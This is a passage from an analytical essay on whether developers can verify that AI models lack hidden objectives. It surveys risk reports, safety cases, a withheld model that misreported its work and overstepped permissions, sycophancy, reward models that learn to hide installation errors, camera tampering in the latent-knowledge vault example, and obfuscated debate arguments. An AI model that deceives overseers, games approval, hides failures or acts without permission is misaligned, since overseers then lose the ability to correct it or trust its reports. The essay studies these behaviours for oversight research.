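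Some of the evidence comes from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

For the overall judgement, the card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The argument there has eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another, which comes closest to a claim about hidden objectives, is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four considerations:

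- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

None of the four is strong enough to support the conclusion alone, so they must be at least partly independent to support it together. Suppose the chance of a hidden objective starts at 20 per cent, and a model that has one would pass each of two checks a third of the time. If the checks are independent and the model passes both, the chance falls to just under 3 per cent. If a model with a hidden objective that passes one check always passes the other, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Evaluation awareness could link the checks,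 since it could affect both the assessment of a new model and the company's experience with earlier ones. Among the argument's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes, that models are better at acting covertly than it thinks, and that relevant traits change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that the expected harm from such misalignment is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. The distinction is sensible given the reward hacking experiments, in which the misbehaviour depended on the kind of task.

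Anthropic has made stronger claims about goals. The argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that it couldn't have undermined the tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This last reason weakens as models improve. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic also examined the model's internals, using methods that included sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

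The judgement can also become less favourable. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic kept the lower level of confidence for Opus 5.5. In November the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with a rating of low for the next Mythos model, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel.

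Outsiders have checked less of this than the announcement might suggest. The testing Anthropic mentions, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research (METR, 2026). It explicitly did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR had access for ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The August report also includes a review by Claude, but this provides little independent verification of a claim about Claude.

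### Safety cases and outside assessors

In other industries, companies often have to make this kind of argument explicitly, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can rest on probabilities and expert judgement, so it does not certify safety in the sense of guaranteeing it. But it lets critics see which evidence each claim depends on.

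OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, extends the idea to training. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It presents full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

The proposed guidelines address several of the problems above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should track whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress if exceeded. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. These measures make a hidden objective less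 likely or easier to notice, but the guidelines set no standard for showing that a model doesn't have one.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. He expects companies under commercial pressure to make weak cases and continue with a stamp of approval. The objection is strongest against cases that rely on the model's good intentions. A case could instead rely on containment, as OpenAI seems to be doing for now. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolating its models. But a model has to leave isolation to be useful, and OpenAI gives alignment more weight as a model gets wider access.

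Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer would have to establish about one kind of hidden aim, subverting the developer's own controls. Training must not have rewarded subversion, strong tests must find no tendency towards it, the model must never have attempted it inside the company, and the model's reasoning must be readable enough for someone to notice an attempt. Given the results for Astra, the last requirement looks hard to meet.

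On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing claims much like these, with access to training data, unreleased models and monitoring records. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is much more access than METR had to Opus 5.5, but less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable.

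### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Also in late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

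OpenAI didn't need to know what GPT-6.1 Astra was optimising for to decide against releasing it. The model may have been optimising to appear successful, or training may just have rewarded reports of finished work, and either would have been reason enough to hold it back. Nor did anyone have to show that the tests were complete, because a violation is easier to confirm than compliance. Unlike the case for releasing Opus 5.5, the case against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra mostly doesn't depend on assumptions about what the tests would have caught.

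OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. If a later version does well on the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned to be honest only about the kinds of action the tests examine. OpenAI would need new tests, or evidence from inside the model, to tell which.

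## Whether human approval measures outcomes or predictions of them

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because people had noticed what was wrong with it. If nobody notices a system's faults, it gets the same approval as a system without them. This problem arises because overseers' judgement can differ from what is good for people. It would remain even if overseers could read a system's objective perfectly, because they would still have to judge whether pursuing that objective would turn out well.

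Overseers usually give their approval before the consequences arrive. For example, a user rates a piece of financial advice at the end of the conversation, but the investment succeeds or fails years later, so its result can't affect the rating. The rating instead measures the user's prediction of the outcome, which depends on what they have seen and already believe, and may be wrong.

### Two programs that look the same

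Suppose a system writes programs and an overseer runs a few visible tests on each. A correct program is worth 10 to its users and a faulty one −10, but both kinds pass the visible tests. The overseer thinks that 80 per cent of the programs that pass are correct, so the expected value of a passing program is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

The overseer's approval is 6 whether the program is correct or faulty. If 80 per cent of programs are correct, the average realised value is also 6, so the overseer is right on average. If training then shifts all of the system's output to faulty programs that pass the tests, approval stays at 6 while the realised value falls to −10.

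When correct and faulty programs receive equal approval, training on approval favours neither, so a small advantage elsewhere can determine which kind the system learns to write. Suppose that when the system tries to write a correct program, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and receives an approval score of 6. Its other attempts fail the visible tests, and the overseer discards them and scores them 0. The average approval for trying is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. A program written only to pass the visible tests always receives 6. Training on approval will favour the second approach, although the first is worth 7 on average and the second −10.

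The overseer in this example isn't careless or biased. Their belief was accurate when they formed it, and training made it false.

### Cases a judge cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), an October preprint, generalises the point about the two programs. Let P(s) be what a judge perceives in case s. The judge's verdict is some function of that perception, g(P(s)), so if P(s) = P(s′), the judge must give s and s′ the same verdict. The judge's perception therefore partitions all possible cases into groups of cases that the judge perceives identically, and the verdict cannot vary within a group.

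Mahran's example is a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer. The reasoning is either valid or flawed and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions, which the judge sorts into ten pairs. A longer marking scheme that still covers only the answer won't separate the two solutions in a pair. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning would let the two judges together tell all twenty solutions apart, but a second judge who also reads only the answer would add nothing. Similarly, ten reviewers who all run the same visible tests can't separate the correct program from the faulty one any better than one reviewer can.

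Most of Mahran's theorems are about how finely a system can tell cases apart. A system that can draw every distinction its judge draws can pass any test the judge can grade, provided every question has an acceptable answer. A system that can't distinguish two cases must get one of them wrong if they need different answers and the judge tries both. Passing can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but a system that fails might still draw it and have failed on purpose. The theorems don't cover what a system uses its abilities for. An assistant that can tell faulty programs from correct ones could remove the faults or hide them.

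The basic point about verdicts does apply to objectives. If one system aims to write correct programs, another aims to pass the visible tests, and the overseer can't tell their programs apart, approval can't favour the first objective. Reward in the mazes likewise couldn't favour door-seeking over red-seeking. A more discerning overseer might still tell the programs apart. Mahran also acknowledges that real perception is graded and noisy, whereas the theory treats two cases as either distinguishable or not. An overseer who notices a fault one time in ten will give faulty programs slightly lower approval on average, and with enough examples training may respond to that difference.

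### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

What does training do when overseers see only part of what happens? Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, imagine an overseer who sees some observations of each run, forms beliefs about what really took place, and compares runs by the total reward they expect each one contains. The overseer's choices follow the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model. An ordinary reward model takes these choices at face value, so it learns how good each run looks. For any run,

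apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where at least one of the last two terms is zero. For the faulty program this is 6 = −10 + 16, and for the correct one it is 6 = 10 − 4.

Lang and colleagues define two ways training can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. A system shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the overseer than the best policy does and the overseer overestimates it more on average. The system that writes programs only to pass the visible tests is an example. A system shows overjustification if the overseer underestimates it less on average than they underestimate the best policy, but its true value is lower. The paper illustrates this with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour on last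 week's work, the adviser understands it better, but they have no time left to plan.

They proved that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. By the equation above, its average overestimate must then be higher than the truly best policy's, or its average underestimate lower. In the first case it shows deceptive inflation, and in the second it shows overjustification.

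In one example, an agent installs software and the overseer reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If a package is missing from the log, the overseer can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. An overseer who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one showing an error, so the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the overseer is too suspicious of missing messages, the agent learns to produce long logs that the overseer would rather not read. Simulated agents switched between these behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted. These are tiny examples designed to make the point, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real systems behave this way.

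The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive. It concerns only what the overseer comes to believe and how good the system looks, so an overseer who found deceptive inflation would still not know whether the system was optimising for approval.

Lang and colleagues also note that the gap disappears if the overseer knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly. Such an overseer would know that every program was now faulty and rate them all at −10. But someone who knew that much about the system would hardly need to judge its individual programs.

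### Modelling the overseer's beliefs

If developers know what an overseer believed, they may be able to correct for mistakes in those beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the robot whose hand was in front of the object it was supposed to grasp. If developers know the evaluators thought the robot was holding the object, they can conclude from the approval that the evaluators like grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

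It isn't always enough to know the overseer's beliefs. Let c be the value of a correct program and f the value of a faulty one. An approval of 6 from an overseer with an 80 per cent belief tells us that

0.8c + 0.2f = 6

The true values, c = 10 and f = −10, fit this equation, but so do c = 5 and f = 10, which would mean the overseer prefers faulty programs. If the overseer also gives −10 to a program with an obvious bug, then f must be −10, and the equation gives c = 10.

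Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four versions of the installation examples with a simulated overseer. Ordinary training never found the best policy, but training that took the overseer's beliefs into account found it three times. They attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback hadn't fully determined the overseer's values.

Overseers can't realistically have probabilities for everything a system might have done, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features. For code, these might be security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The overseer's rating is the sum, over all features, of how strongly they think the feature is present multiplied by how much they like it. The true values are recoverable if the actual features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the overseer perceived in the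 examples. This means the examples have to give the overseer enough different impressions to separate their opinions of the features.

In one case, the overseer rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the overseer never knowingly rates a vulnerability, the ratings are consistent with liking them. All the values can be recovered by adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the overseer notices, even though the overseer is still wrong about the earlier piece. So feedback that contains mistakes can reveal what people want, as long as somebody knows what the mistakes are.

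That condition is hard to meet because the developer has to know which features the overseer cares about, what the overseer believed about each example, and which features the code has. Learning that people dislike vulnerabilities doesn't help anyone find unnoticed ones. Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of the overseer's beliefs is unrealistic. They suggest a looser model that can represent everything the exact one could, perhaps built from the internal representations of a large AI model. This would help only if those representations tracked what the code does, rather than what a human would believe about it.

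### Does approval rise without correctness?

An experiment seemed to show this happening with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged work the models produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

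Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted 47.9 per cent of faulty programs, up from 29.6 per cent. In one of the two question-answering experiments, they accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

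The programming experiment closely resembles the example of the visible tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

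The result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They think the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but the 2024 figures shouldn't be used to estimate how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

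### Flattery in a released model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people can give as soon as they read a reply. If the model encourages a user to make an impulsive decision, the user can therefore approve of the advice before finding out how the decision turns out.

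In Mahran's terms, the expert testers who felt that something was off may have been distinguishing cases that the users' ratings did not. But more discerning testers are of little use if developers let users' ratings overrule them.

OpenAI's account doesn't show that users were mispredicting outcomes, because people may enjoy agreement even when they know it is flattery. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed to know how users fared after taking the model's advice and whether they still approved of that advice afterwards.

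### Feedback with hindsight

If approval goes wrong because it comes too early, one remedy is to ask for it later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Customers got a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their requirement. For buying a suitable product, they got the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid, so the maximum was 1.

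The researchers used a large language model to play the customer and give feedback. They trained some assistants on feedback given at the end of the conversation, and others on feedback given after a simulated purchase revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. When assistants were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. In one example, an assistant trained this way falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The assistant trained on feedback from after the purchase correctly said that none of the televisions did.

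The researchers then had 200 people use the trained assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
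| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the assistants and slightly preferred the worse one. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. This is good evidence that approval can fail to measure outcomes, and that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal. However, the researchers chose the customers' requirements, and people may judge more carefully when spending their own money on things they want.

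Liang and colleagues explain why a simulated outcome can help even if the simulator is imperfect. An assistant can raise a customer's expectations by describing a product too favourably, but if the simulator never sees the conversation, the description can't affect the simulated outcome. The assistant therefore gains nothing by misleading the customer about how the purchase will turn out. But it can still influence what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates one brand, training will reward the assistant for recommending that brand, even if it deceives neither the simulator nor the customer.

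### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

Delayed feedback would also help the overseer who reviews programs. Suppose the overseer waits a month before rating each one, and 30 per cent of the faulty programs fail in that time. Out of 100 programs that passed the visible tests, 80 are correct, 6 fail during the month, and 14 are faulty but still running. The overseer can't distinguish the 14 from the 80, so approval for a program that has survived the month is

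(80 × 10 + 14 × (−10)) / 94 = 7.0

A correct program now gets 7.0. A faulty one gets −10 if it fails and 7.0 if it doesn't, or 1.9 on average. Trying to write a correct program succeeds 70 per cent of the time and earns 4.9 on average, so training no longer favours ordinary faulty programs. But a program whose fault never appears within a month always gets 7.0, which is more than it got without the delay. Training would now favour faults that take longer to appear.

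The overseer could wait longer, but some outcomes take decades. Nobody can rate pension advice by its results until the customer retires, and by then the developer will have replaced the system that gave it many times. In the meantime, developers have to train on something else, such as how the customer feels after a year, which is still partly a prediction. People have the same difficulty with customs whose effects take a generation to appear, and may keep a custom because it seems beneficial even if it isn't.

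The person giving feedback never sees some outcomes. If someone uses a vulnerability in a program to copy customers' data without leaving a trace, the owner will be just as satisfied after ten years as on the first day. Mahran's argument about verdicts applies here too, because a judge can't distinguish outcomes that look the same, even in hindsight. People also can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant had talked one of them out of a suitable product, that person's second rating would have been no better informed than the first.

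When an outcome is irreversible, feedback may come too late or not at all. If a patient stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and dies, the developer may learn that the advice was bad, but the patient can't benefit from the correction or leave a rating. If the developer collects delayed ratings only from people who can still give them, the worst results will be missing. A disaster that can happen only once provides no feedback to train on beforehand.

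Simulation avoids both the wait for real outcomes and the harm they can involve, which is why Liang and colleagues use it. But a simulated death or data breach is still a prediction, made by the simulator instead of the overseer. It improves on the overseer's prediction when the simulator is more accurate and the system can't influence the simulator. Developers need real outcomes to check the simulator's accuracy, and these are scarcest when outcomes are late, hidden or irreversible. Liang and colleagues expect that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations than theirs, which only had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement.

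## Whether help from AI systems extends what overseers can certify

Overseers who can't detect a fault might ask an AI system that can. A system that can hide a data breach from its users probably has information about the breach, and if it reported that information, overseers could stop approving outcomes that only look good. But the report helps only if it is honest, and overseers would have to verify its honesty with less information than the system has.

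### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while the vault's owners watch through a camera. The system includes a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they will like.

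Many series of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a robber away from a diamond, while another lets him take it and put a picture of it in front of the security camera, and both would produce the same video. A model that predicts the camera will still show a diamond after the theft must somehow represent the trick. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of information latent knowledge.

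Developers could add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then rely on it in scenarios people can't follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. If people are right about every training scenario, the two give the same answers throughout training. But when a robber fools the camera completely, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

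The overseer faced a similar problem with the agent in the corridor and could learn something by moving the coin. The equivalent test here would need a scenario that fools people, together with the correct answer, which the people it fools can't supply. A labelling mistake makes the problem worse, because training then favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. A simulator's answers would also add no information to human approval, so the system would still gain by tampering with the camera.

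### Better labels and simpler reporters

One possible fix is to obtain correct labels for scenarios that would fool an ordinary observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the result. Suppose this operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, and the observer thinks only of others. A reporter that simulates the observer will answer wrongly, but one that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws will answer correctly and pass the training.

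AI assistants could help an operator understand attacks that no unaided person could devise, by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. In their counterexample, a network learns to predict the world with much less computing power than assistants need to learn to explain it. Predicting how proteins fold, for example, may take far less computation than explaining why a particular protein folds as it does. The predictor could then use facts that people and their assistants have not discovered with the same computing power. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people would answer every training question correctly but miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors unknown to them.

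Another fix leaves the labels alone and penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 units to describe and the dictionary takes 200, the penalty favours the translator. But the simulator's length depends only on how people reason, while the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. If the predictor represents individual atoms, the entry for "diamond on a pedestal" may be enormous. If the dictionary takes 5,000 units, the same penalty favours the simulator.

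Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computing time, because a translator can save time by reusing work the predictor has already done. They say this could also fail if the training questions are too easy for the saving to matter, but they couldn't rule out that some set of questions would make it work.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a fix as a failure if anyone can describe one plausible situation in which it goes wrong. Its counterexamples therefore don't show that real reporters would become human simulators. The standard is still the right one for a certificate, which has to hold in every situation it covers.

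### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this informal argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system believes is most likely. A sufficiently capable and well-informed system is correct whenever it is honest, so rewarding correct answers looks like a promising way to train honesty.

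Training a system on evaluators' judgements can fail to make it honest in two ways. If the evaluators make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible in training will reproduce their judgements instead of reporting its own beliefs. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the outcome depends on the training method. A method that is indifferent between systems with equally good results may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluators. Friedl and colleagues don't estimate how likely each is. Their theorem assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it shows that the problem remains even when there are no unfamiliar concepts to translate.

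A solution must therefore make training favour honest systems over dishonest ones that earn the same feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it in deployment for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. The model might learn how good answers change as oversight improves, and extrapolate beyond any evaluator used in training. But it might equally well extrapolate to the answers an extremely diligent human would want, and that human still wouldn't know about the transistors.

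### Looking for knowledge inside the model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) describes a method for training a probe on a model's activations without human labels. The method turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe gives each statement a probability, and training pushes the two probabilities towards adding up to 1. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 are consistent, while 0.9 and 0.8 are not. Because nobody supplies the right answers, the probe can't learn mistakes from human labels.

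However, many things other than truth follow the same rule. One is whether a statement ends in "Yes", so the method first removes the average difference between statements ending in "Yes" and those ending in "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either. Consistency also can't separate a translator from a simulator, because a person who would answer yes to a question would not answer no, so a representation of human opinion would pass too.

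*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also raises the possibility that the probe's performance comes mostly from the paired statements and very little from the consistency rule. Researchers still rely on human answers at the end, because the probe separates the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. They choose the assignment that gets more than half of the questions right.

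To test such methods, researchers need models that hold information their answers contradict. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) used models trained to err on cue, so researchers can check whether a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One of them wrote replies suited to a female user but, if asked, denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques.

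In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply, and the model revealed its secret as it continued. These techniques didn't examine the model's internals. They resemble the hidden-objective audit in which a model wrote the user's side of the conversation, and broader training in concealment might defeat both approaches. In both cases the researchers also knew the answer in advance, whereas nobody can check a model's report of a fact that no human knows.

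### Debate and its analogy with computation

Overseers may not have to trust an AI assistant if they can have two assistants argue against each other. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They took the idea from complexity theory, where a weak checker can settle questions about computations far too long for it to follow if two powerful opponents debate the answer.

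Suppose Alice claims that a program answers "yes" after a million steps, and Bob denies it. Alice states what the program's memory contained halfway through, and Bob picks the half he thinks contains an error. They divide that half the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which a judge can check. Similarly, two AI systems arguing about a large change to a company's software might narrow their dispute to which version of a library is installed.

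Debate works only if Bob can find the error in Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest debater can prevent that. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but the check doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge the wrong one and lose. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier experiments.

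### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is. Alice then chooses one and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

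Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess, and Alice would win nine times out of ten. Now he can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 0.1, and by at most 0.01 if she does the same in the next round. Since her reward is proportional to his error, obfuscation earns her very little.

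The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An honest Alice can answer every smaller claim that might come up.
- The argument is stable. If each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number.
- The human verdict on the final claim is correct.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever strategy Alice has adopted.

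Arguments are more stable in some subjects than in others. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps is certain to fail if exactly one step is always wrong, even if each step has only a 10 per cent chance of error, so ρ is 10.

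The difference grows quickly with the depth of the debate. An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With five levels, this is 1/4,096 for the drug and 1/1,000,000 for the proof. Bob has to keep his errors below this reward to prevent a dishonest Alice from doing as well. The computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed and exponentially with the number of claims at each level.

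If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects correct arguments along with incorrect ones, so it gives up completeness for approximate soundness. The soundness is only approximate because the theorem limits Alice's average reward, which doesn't ensure that she loses every dishonest debate. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

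The assumption about human verdicts is also strong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate let human judgements define what is correct. Its own guarantees include a rate at which people carry out checks wrongly, but someone still has to supply that rate. If people approve of a plan because they mispredict its outcome, even a perfectly honest debate about what they would approve of will reproduce their mistake.

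### Whether debate helps real judges

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people working without it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 participants and five conditions. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant picked one of two statements, read an argument about them, and chose again. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns each. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one statement,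 true or false, while the participant asked it questions.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the participants who read debates had started below chance, so even random changes of mind would have moved their accuracy towards 50 per cent. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent. A training signal with that accuracy would still reward the wrong answer about a third of the time.

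The comparison with consultancy also somewhat overstates debate's advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen, and recommends letting it choose. But debate seems less likely to mislead people who start out right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 8.6 per cent of cases after a debate and 22.9 per cent after a consultancy.

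Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. They also cite two 2026 studies that used debate in training. Kenton and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that it improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

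### From correct answers to the intended objective

Debate or an honest assistant might let overseers establish that a system's answers are correct, including answers they couldn't have judged alone. They can infer from those answers that the system has the intended objective only if a system with a different objective would have got at least one of the checked answers wrong.

Without that premise, a system that optimises for being correct, one that optimises for winning debates and one that optimises for being put into use may all give the same correct answers. As in the corridor, the overseer can't tell from the answers which system they have. Better oversight still helps, because it rules out any system whose objective leads to errors that the judge can now detect.

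Safety arguments try either to supply the premise or to do without it. Penalties on complexity or computing time are meant to make training favour honest answers over dishonest ones that would get the same feedback, but they are vulnerable to the counterexamples involving strange predictors and easy questions. An argument based on a model's internals would have to show that the model's answers come from what it represents as true, and would still have to rule out other goals.

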